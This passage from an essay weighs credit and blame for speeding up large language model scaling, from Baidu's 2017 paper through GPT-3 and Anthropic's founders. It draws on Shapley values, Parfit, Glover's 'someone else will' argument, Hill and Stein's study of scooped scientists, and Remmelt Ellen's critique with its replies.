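The Shapley value can divide the credit, because its shares always add up to the whole. It also works with quantities such as months. Suppose that L and A together bring the demonstration forward by 15 months, L and B by only 9 because B's insight is less complete, and L alone by 3 because someone there will act on a hunch. All three together also bring it forward by 15. Averaging the months each one adds over the six orders in which they could join gives L 10 months, A 4 and B 1. The but-for test gives L 15 months and A 6, a total of 21 when only 15 were gained. The figures are invented,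 but real estimates of how much each researcher sped up AI have the same problem when made separately, so their sum can't be relied on to give the true total.

### When a published result goes unused

The example treats A and B as equals, but a laboratory may act on one result and ignore another that anyone could have read. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar puzzle from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to break, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

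Their definition of a cause depends on which rock hit, so Suzy is a cause and Billy isn't. Her degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases we allow. It is 1/2 if Billy's rock must hit whenever hers doesn't, and 1 if we can imagine him missing.

If B's result is public but ignored, the division of credit depends on what the laboratory would have done without A. The table lists the shares of L, A and B, in that order, on the assumption that a backup would have worked.

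| Role of B's result | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the decision alongside A, and either is enough | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Ignored, and the laboratory would never have turned to it | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Ignored, but the laboratory would have turned to it without A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Not used directly, but A could not have existed without it | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

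B's Shapley value is the same whether B's result helped persuade the laboratory or was available but unused, because the value depends only on which combinations of results would have been enough. That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks credit should go to the work that people used.

Baidu's 2017 paper is hard to place in the table. OpenAI's researchers knew of it by January 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues cited it. But the GPT-3 paper's note on contributions says that Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and that they used scaling laws to guide decisions about the size of the model and its data. So OpenAI's own measurements directly led to GPT-3. Baidu's paper would have been an imperfect substitute for them, since it mainly forecast the benefit of more data and OpenAI needed a reason to build a much larger model.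 But it may also have given OpenAI's team the idea of measuring power laws. Baidu's Shapley share could be anything from zero to a third, depending on which of these roles its paper played.

Sutskever's requests for computing power in 2017 suggest that OpenAI might also have made the bet without a formula from anyone. In that case, OpenAI gets all the credit under all three rules, and none goes to either source of the insight.

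### The names on the two papers

The rules assume that the contributors are separate, but in the scaling case they overlap. Amodei worked at Baidu, then co-wrote OpenAI's scaling-law paper and led the GPT-3 project. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper are also among the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper.

Four of the ten later co-founded Anthropic: Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, including those four, Clark, and Ben Mann, who appears on some lists of Anthropic's co-founders but not others. At least 25 of the 31 were therefore not among the founders. Both papers state who did what, and the table gives the main entries for the five founders at issue and for Radford and Sutskever.

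| Person | Scaling-law paper | GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Led the research with McCandlish | Predicted further gains with McCandlish; studied how models learn from examples in their instructions |
| McCandlish | Led the research with Kaplan | Shared that work with Kaplan; led the analysis of scaling |
| Amodei | Gave guidance throughout | Designed and led the research; helped build and train the models |
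| Brown | Helped build the fast transformer | Helped build, train and test the models |
| Clark | Commented on the work | Led the analysis of ethical impacts |
| Radford | Helped build the fast transformer and the text collection | First showed that language models can learn from a few examples; helped prepare the data |
| Sutskever | Commented on the work | Argued early for scaling this kind of model; advised five colleagues |

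These notes are better evidence than later interviews, because the teams published them before Anthropic existed and colleagues could object to an inflated claim. But the founders were still partly describing their own work, since all five were among the ten people who wrote the text of the GPT-3 paper.

The note strongly supports the view that Amodei mattered most among the five, at least for GPT-3. It gives much weaker support for treating the five as a unit. Clark's stated work concerned bias, misuse and other effects of the model, and nothing in the note suggests that GPT-3 would have been smaller or later without him.

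Both notes also leave out people who may have been essential, such as whoever approved the computing budget. In their acknowledgements, Brown and colleagues thank Luan for "initial support in scaling up this project" and all of OpenAI's infrastructure and supercomputing teams. They also thank Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two safety researchers who did not co-found Anthropic, for early discussions of scaling language models. The acknowledgements don't show whether those discussions were decisive or trivial.

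No rule can calculate one person's share of the credit from such records, because every rule depends on what would have happened with a different team. Thirty-one people can form more than two billion different groups, and we know the result for only one. Suppose, for simplicity, that GPT-3 needed the rest of the team and someone to lead it. If only Amodei could have led it, his Shapley share is 1/2. If Radford could have led it just as well, Amodei's share falls to 1/6. The statement that Amodei "designed and led the research" is true in both cases.

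The answer also depends on whether OpenAI counts as one contributor or many. If n people at the laboratory are all necessary, and either A or B can supply the insight, each source of the insight has a Shapley value of

1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

A source gets the credit only if it arrives second to last, after all n people and before its rival. Each source gets 1/6 if the laboratory counts as a single contributor, but only 1/1,056, or less than a tenth of one per cent, if it counts as 31 necessary people. Listing OpenAI's staff individually would therefore reduce the share of Baidu's paper to almost nothing, even though the paper would be just as useful.

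### Why famous people get more than their share

The credit people receive often has little to do with any of these rules. In a 1968 paper, Merton described how famous scientists tend to get more credit than obscure ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who already have plenty receive more. He found it mainly in collaborations between people of different standing and in cases where a famous and an obscure scientist independently made the same discovery.

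Much of the fame of GPT-3's contributors came after the project. Amodei now runs one of the largest AI companies, so journalists and historians have good reason to go back through his earlier work. Nick Ryder, who helped build the large models, run the training experiments and write the paper, gets much less attention. Later fame can therefore make a person's part in an earlier project look larger than it was, and critics assigning blame will focus on the same few people.

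In 1980, Stephen Stigler proposed the law that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He attributed the law to Merton so that it would apply to itself. Georges Lemaître, for example, derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble. In scaling research, the "Chinchilla" law is named after DeepMind's 2022 model, although Rosenfeld's group had published a formula with the same core in 2019.

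A misleading name can still be fair. People had watched Halley's comet for many centuries before Edmond Halley, but he was the first to predict its return. OpenAI's researchers can defend their reputation for scaling laws in a similar way, since they used the laws to forecast what a much larger model would do and then helped build it. The economist George Stigler, Stephen's father, went further and argued that when scientists ignore a valid theory and later accept a restatement of it, the field wasn't ready the first time. That would excuse the neglect of Baidu's paper a little too easily, because a field can also ignore a result when its authors are less prominent.

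### What scientists lose by coming second

How much credit goes to being first is hard to measure, because a team that loses a race may abandon its work and leave no trace. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by using the same protein database they used to count independent discoveries. The database keeps each structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months.

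They looked for cases where two or more teams had uploaded the same or a very similar structure before any version was public. The losing team had finished its work without seeing the winner's entry, so it would probably have come first if the winner hadn't existed. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects.

In one race to determine an enzyme's structure, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and the database released it two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prestigious journal and received 39.

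That result was fairly typical. On average, the losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations, which left it with 44 per cent of the pair's total. Most of the gap came from differences in where the papers were published, and it shrank to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein allowed for the journal. Scientists on losing teams also received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer.

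The winners weren't chosen at random, so some of these differences could exist because the winning teams were better. But the races were hard to predict, and obscure laboratories often beat prominent ones. Hill and Stein also adjusted for the differences between teams that they could observe.

Reputation mattered more than finishing first:

| Winner | Loser | Winner's share of citations | Loser's share |
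|---|---|---|---|
| High-reputation laboratory | Little-known laboratory | 65% | 35% |
| Little-known laboratory | High-reputation laboratory | 46% | 54% |

Winning added 11 percentage points to a laboratory's share, whereas a strong reputation added 19. The Matthew effect predicts this result, which is much better evidence than anecdotes because both teams had solved nearly the same problem at nearly the same time. It doesn't prove that readers were unfair. In Hill and Stein's model, busy readers use a laboratory's reputation as a clue to the quality of its work, and the clue may sometimes be right.

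Scientists also overestimated the danger from rivals. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent saw a 27 per cent chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it, while the actual rate in the database was about 3 per cent. They expected a scooped paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations, almost three times the real penalty. This is a reason to discount the fear of the OpenAI employee who described "white-knuckling it" while the company held back the GPT-3 paper.

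Another result from the study suggests that being beaten to GPT-3 may have delayed OpenAI's rivals. Teams that were beaten before they had uploaded a structure took 1.4 years longer to get from experiment to upload than teams that were beaten afterwards. The teams beaten before uploading used some of the extra time to add structures and analysis.

The comparison with AI is limited because two teams can both get a protein's shape right, whereas two scaling papers may differ in their data, their formula and what a developer can do with them. Baidu also published about two years before OpenAI, so the two weren't in a close race. Rosenfeld's group is a better parallel, since it published a joint formula four months before OpenAI and is now much less famous for it. Hill and Stein's figures suggest that a small academic group could publish first and still get less than half the credit.

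### The renewed argument over Baidu

In late 2024, people in AI circles began arguing again about whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* describes the argument. Software appears to have reworded the article, changing "laws" in the title of OpenAI's paper to "legal guidelines", so it is usable evidence of what people were arguing about but not of anyone's exact words.

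The article cites a podcast from that November, in which Amodei again recalled his speech experiments at Baidu in 2014. His recollection supports the claim that people at Baidu knew bigger was better. It doesn't show that they had a scaling law in 2014, and Baidu's 2017 paper is far stronger evidence for its priority.

The article blurs this distinction by describing the scaling law as the principle that more data and parameters make a model more intelligent. That principle is closer to the scaling hypothesis than to a formula for predicting error. When the term is used this loosely, Baidu, OpenAI and many earlier researchers can all claim to have been first.

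People also argued over whether China or the United States deserved the credit, but this division fits the facts poorly. Baidu's laboratory was in Silicon Valley and some of its staff moved to American rivals, so a count by country would have to include some of the same people on both sides.

OpenAI had openly acknowledged Baidu's work in May 2020, when Brown and colleagues cited the 2017 paper as one of four studies that had found a smooth power law. They gave it the same prominence as the work of Rosenfeld's group and OpenAI's own scaling-law paper. Later writers often cited only the OpenAI paper. The 2024 debate could therefore change how much credit Baidu's researchers receive, but it produced no new evidence about how much they had earned. Amodei had worked at both companies, so he stood to look prescient whichever one got the credit.

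## Moving from causation to blame

A fair division of credit would not settle whether anyone did wrong. Someone who causes harm may have had no way to see it coming, or may have chosen the least bad option available. Besides causation, blame depends on what the person could foresee, what they intended, and what else they could have done.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this and saves someone else's life by an act that also kills the man immediately and painlessly. Parfit holds that Y acts rightly, even though Y kills the man, and calls X the real murderer. The man was about to die anyway, and he would have lived if X had acted differently.

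Chockler and Halpern also proposed measuring people's blame by the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear, given what they knew before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

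Uncertainty can reduce blame without removing it. Amodei remembers thinking in 2019 that language models had about an even chance of working, and someone who saw those odds can't later claim that nobody expected success. OpenAI had also warned in its April 2018 charter that AI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It later held back the GPT-3 paper for months, partly out of concern about advanced AI. The people at OpenAI may still have misjudged how soon rivals would react.

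The evidence about intention is more favourable to the safety-motivated researchers. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and correct it. According to Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result to allow time to make the model safe. If that is right, he wanted OpenAI to scale quickly but did not intend a race. The charge against the group is then recklessness, meaning that they knowingly took a risk without a good enough reason. People most often defend the risk by saying that somebody else would have done the same.

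### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The standard discussion of this defence is *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover. He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way.

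Most of us distrust the argument because it would also excuse a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do the job. But Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, since the answer depends on how we describe the act. The result would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but if biologists took such jobs only when an equally able person would otherwise have taken them, there would be no more weapons than before. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous, as it might be for a country that disarms alone.

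Glover thinks the side effects of taking the job are a better objection. A scientist who declines could look for more useful research, which the next candidate might not bother to do. Taking it would make the job more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite, whereas a candidate who failed to get the job would only complain about the shortage of posts. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

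These side effects matter more than usual when the person is known for worrying about the danger. If researchers who fear advanced AI train the world's largest language model, their colleagues may conclude that it can't be very risky. The effects also depend on how famous the person is. Glover observes that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have an enormous effect, while most people's refusals attract little notice. In 2019 Amodei was well known among safety researchers but much less so elsewhere, so a public refusal might have influenced people at OpenAI more than managers at Google.

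Glover uses "spiral" for a side effect that feeds on itself. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, which lowers confidence further. An AI race works similarly, since rivals respond to each impressive model by spending more, which gives others a reason to build the next one. A laboratory that helped to change its rivals' minds can't treat their later decisions as ones they would have made anyway.

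### Two shooters and a later rival

The defence fails most clearly when several people cause the same harm and each says the others would have caused it anyway. In Parfit's simplest example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him.

1. Without X's shot, the man would still have died, so X's act made no difference.
2. Without Y's shot, he would also have died, so Y's act made no difference.
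3. If an act is wrong only when it leaves someone worse off, neither X nor Y did anything wrong, which is absurd.
4. Without either shot, the man would have lived. Parfit concludes that each acted wrongly, because each act belongs to a set of acts that together harmed him.

Without a limit, this rule would include bystanders. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, and that group doesn't include Astaire.

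If OpenAI and Google had each announced a GPT-3 in May 2020, and either announcement would have started the race, neither company could have excused itself by pointing to the other. The actual case differs because only OpenAI announced one, and the defence relies on what a rival would have done later. If X shoots a man whom Y would have shot a year later, X has still shortened his life by a year. On the earlier estimate, a rival would most likely have taken another 12 to 18 months to match GPT-3. Critics can therefore fairly blame OpenAI for making large language models arrive sooner, if the earlier arrival did harm, but not for their existence.

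### When the defence succeeds and when it fails

The defence succeeds completely if someone else would certainly step in at once and do at least as much harm, and if refusing would have no useful side effects. Glover imagines a weapons scientist with a large family, little influence and almost no chance of another job. If only the consequences matter, it is hard to say what good he would do by refusing.

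If the replacement would come later or might not come at all, the defence reduces blame without removing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival would follow in one year and a 20 per cent chance that none would for five years. Refusing would then cause an average delay of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 years. People who call something "almost certain to happen anyway" tend to overlook the small chance of a long delay.

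The defence fails when each actor relies on the others to make it true. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which the results are bad if enough people do something, but no single person seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. Something close to this happened with scaling. In 2017 Sutskever justified buying more processors by pointing to Google's. In 2019 Microsoft's technology chief worried about falling behind Google and OpenAI. Each could truthfully say that others were competing, and each gave the others a reason to continue. If we accepted that excuse from all of them, nobody would be to blame for a race they could have avoided together.

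It doesn't follow that one laboratory should simply have stopped. In another of Parfit's examples, two people each choose between two options. The best outcome requires both to choose the second, but a mismatch is worse than both choosing the first. If both choose the first, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, but together they could have done better. Parfit says that each should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better, and persuaded the others if they could.

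OpenAI had considered this kind of cooperation. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But the promise applied only near the end of a race. There seems to be no public record of anyone at OpenAI proposing a limit on language models to Google or DeepMind in 2019. Critics may find it easier to condemn OpenAI for not trying to arrange such a limit than for not stopping.

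People also excuse themselves by saying that their own part was too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry. Glover holds that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. In an election, by contrast, a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. Speeding up AI is more like stealing beans, because the weeks saved by different people add up.

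A person might also act unfairly without harming anyone. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others must push harder, but he doesn't think it is unfair to stay at home on election day. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, points out that someone who cares about fairness may object to free-riding even if it burdens nobody. On that view, a laboratory that gains a lead from its rivals' caution does something wrong even if the lead proves harmless.

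The defence also creates a problem for the OpenAI group. Parfit imagines that four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and that a fifth person is available. One of the five could instead save ten other people single-handed. He should do so, because the miners will survive without him. Similarly, if somebody else was certain to scale language models, the group could have spent those years on safety research instead. To justify scaling the models themselves, they needed to believe that it mattered who did it first, which means they expected to make a difference.

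### Ellen's case against the group

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a long case against the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic. He says it is not a balanced analysis. His three main charges about their years at OpenAI are that they scaled GPT as fast as they could, that they published the scaling laws and a description of GPT-3, and that they built the model OpenAI then released through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model over the internet.

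His moral claims go further. He argues that anyone who wants more time for safety shouldn't publish ways to go faster, and that being less reckless than a competitor is still reckless. He also thinks the group's reputation made the damage worse. In his view, people worried about AI would have known to oppose an openly careless company if it had scaled GPT, but many supported the group because its members were trusted colleagues. He contrasts them with Timnit Gebru, a researcher who lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on whether language models were getting too big.

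None of this follows from the facts alone. A reader could accept every date and author list in Ellen's account and still think the gamble was reasonable. Some of his factual claims are also wrong or too strong.

| Ellen's claim | First-hand evidence |
|---|---|
| Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Largely right. The GPT-3 paper says he designed and led the research. The GPT-2 paper lists him and Sutskever last, as equal contributors. |
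| Most of Anthropic's seven founders wrote the scaling-law paper | Right, since four did. |
| The GPT-3 paper appeared in December 2020, after the API | Wrong. It appeared on 28 May 2020, two weeks before OpenAI announced the API. |
| No other company was prepared to train on text at this scale | Wrong about the text. Google trained T5 on about a trillion word fragments of web text in 2019, over three times as many as GPT-3. Right about size, since no rival's dense model had more than 17 billion parameters. |
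| OpenAI released GPT-3 commercially through Microsoft | Misleading. OpenAI sold access itself, and Microsoft licensed the model that September. |

Ellen also relies on Hao's conclusion that other companies did not put large sums into scaling until ChatGPT. This is true of the largest sums, but DeepMind and Google had both spent heavily on very large models before then. DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, and Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. His guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years is more defensible, but it concerns the whole company since its founding, so it doesn't measure what the safety-motivated researchers added.

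The charge about scaling is the best supported. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale gradually. If so, he had a slower alternative and rejected it. According to the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI used only part of the cluster, but that doesn't contradict Hao's account of what he wanted. Luan's separate recollection also supports Ellen's claim that an enlarged GPT-2 helped win Microsoft's investment.

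Publishing the scaling laws is easier to criticise as a choice than as a cause of the race. The group could have trained GPT-3 without publishing them, so it would have given up fairly little by holding them back. But the GPT-3 paper did more to convince other laboratories. Its discussion of wider effects covers misuse, bias and energy use, but not competition between companies, although OpenAI had named that danger in its charter two years earlier.

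Some of the influence spread without publication. Hao writes that when the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind, he took an OpenAI memo in favour of scaling language models and circulated it there soon after. This supports Ellen's view that safety researchers spread the idea, but it also means that keeping the papers secret would have done less good.

Releasing the API probably did the most to make GPT-3 famous, but it is the weakest charge against this group. By Ellen's own account, Amodei didn't want a quick commercial release and felt that Altman had misled him. Ellen argues that he should have expected this from a company that called itself open and a chief executive with a record of manipulating people. Ellen is therefore accusing him of poor foresight, which is serious because his plan to scale first and make the model safe afterwards depended on controlling the release.

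### The replies and how well they answer him

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong. He said that neither Hao nor Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, was a reliable source on Anthropic. He also disagreed that Anthropic had published no important safety research and that commercial success had no place in a safety strategy. He added that he had written down what would make him resign, including a serious violation of the company's safety policy, and had promised himself not to count his pay as a reason to stay.

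This is some evidence about Anthropic, since he has seen information that outsiders haven't, but it is a weak reply to the charges about GPT-3. He joined after those events, the sources he named were ones he considered unreliable on Anthropic, and he said he didn't have time for a more detailed response. He didn't mention the errors about the GPT-3 paper's date and Google's training data, which are specific and easy to check. Correcting them would still leave most of the charge about scaling in place.

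Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, answered the criticism that he and other safety-minded investors had made the company possible. He said its founders could easily have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thought they turned to investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. He also gives much of his money to AI safety, so larger returns allow him to give more.

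Tallinn is well placed to know, though he has an interest in the answer. Later investors supplied far more money than the first round, which makes his claim plausible. But if the founders chose him to reduce the pressure for profit, then his money wasn't fully replaceable, because a venture capitalist's money might have produced a different company. He conceded that his investment might have signalled approval and helped with recruitment, both side effects of the kind Glover described. Someone else who could have invested declined, partly to avoid giving that signal and partly for fear of becoming biased in the company's favour.

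The claim also doesn't cover GPT-3, which was finished before Anthropic existed. It may even strengthen the criticism of the OpenAI years, because well-known AI researchers can raise money easily and these researchers owed much of their standing to GPT-3.

Other defenders accept that the group sped up AI progress but argue that this was worth it. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on advanced models, only people who don't worry about it will build them. They think this matters more than the delay that refusing would cause. Safety research also needs powerful models to study, so a year without them may be worth little. Some add that waiting would have created a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep getting cheaper until someone suddenly trains a far more powerful model. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, judged in hindsight that avoiding this mattered more than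 all the extra direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

The argument can be written as a comparison. Let d be the number of years by which the group advanced AI, r the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe from each extra year of preparation, and s the reduction from having safety-minded people at the frontier. The gamble pays off if

s > r × d

If a year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, and the group advanced AI by between three months and two years, its presence must lower the risk by between a quarter of a point and two points to offset the lost time. Nobody has measured r, the reduction from a year of preparation, or s, the reduction from the group's presence. Defenders tend to think r is small because they doubt that anyone can do much useful safety work before the advanced models exist. Ellen doubts that anyone can make such systems safe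 at all, and so thinks s is close to zero.

Accounting for the overhang reduces the estimated harm of going faster, but the size of that reduction is also uncertain. Ellen objects that training large models increases demand for chips, which leads manufacturers to produce more of them. That seems right for the years after ChatGPT, when language models drew enormous investment into data centres. The objection makes the benefit Christiano describes smaller, but it doesn't show that there was none.

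The argument depends on timing more than either side usually admits. One of its defenders conceded that Anthropic's leaders had significantly advanced AI, and applied the argument mainly to the next engineer who joins a laboratory, whose effect on the date is tiny. It works well for someone joining a race already under way, but less well for a group deciding in 2019 whether to train a model ten times larger than any previous dense model, when there was much less of a frontier to join. The safety benefits of the OpenAI years are also hard to identify. OpenAI kept its lead in language models when the group left, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. A defender can count Anthropic's later achievements as benefits, but only to the extent that its founders needed GPT-3 to reach them.

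Taking a risk can wrong people who never agreed to it, even when the odds are good. An investor may gamble their own savings on favourable odds, but needs permission to gamble a neighbour's. So even if the group didn't make the world more dangerous on balance, critics could still object that a few researchers had no right to decide for everyone else.

### Credit and blame must use the same history

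If the group advanced scaling by two years, it advanced both the benefits and the dangers by two years. Its members can't claim a smaller effect when people blame them than when people praise them.

Anthropic comes close to this mistake when it credits its founders with "the discovery of scaling laws" while Clark says the whole process felt inevitable. Both statements can be true, because credit for an achievement doesn't require that nobody else could have managed it. Darwin deserves credit for natural selection even though Wallace discovered it too. Anthropic's and Clark's statements conflict only if the company also claims that its founders changed the course of AI.

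Critics can make the opposite mistake. Whether they can blame the group depends on why they deny that it was original. If they think the scaling laws were obvious and any laboratory would soon have acted on them, they can't also hold the group responsible for the entire race. But critics who say that Baidu published first can still blame OpenAI, because Baidu never built the model.

Ellen mostly avoids the contradiction because he rejects the idea that scaling was inevitable. But he concedes that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and he quotes Hao's report that Brockman and Altman also wanted the largest model. The more they wanted it, the less a refusal by the safety-motivated researchers would have changed. He can still say that those researchers share the blame with the other leaders, as Parfit's two shooters do, but not that they alone determined when scaling happened.

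Several positions between the extremes are coherent:

- The group discovered little that was new but had a large effect, because it acted on what others had only published. This requires evidence that rivals would have waited.
- The group did original work but had a small effect, because others were close behind. It then deserves scientific credit, but only a little credit or blame for what followed.
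- The group had a large effect and deserves little blame, because it had good reason to think that a careful laboratory in the lead would make AI safer. This depends on what it knew in 2019 and on whether its plan to control the release was realistic.
- The group had a small effect and still deserves some blame. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has taken the same risk as one who doesn't, and a researcher can be reckless about a race that would have started anyway.
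- The group deserves blame for the decision to scale but little for the API. This requires evidence that it lacked the power to stop the release and couldn't reasonably have predicted it.

Glover separates judging an act from judging the person who does it, because we can admire someone's honesty or courage and still think their principles led them to the wrong decision. A critic can therefore call the decision to build GPT-3 a mistake without accusing the people who made it of pretending to care about safety. For the same reason, defenders can't show that the decision was right by showing that those people were sincere.
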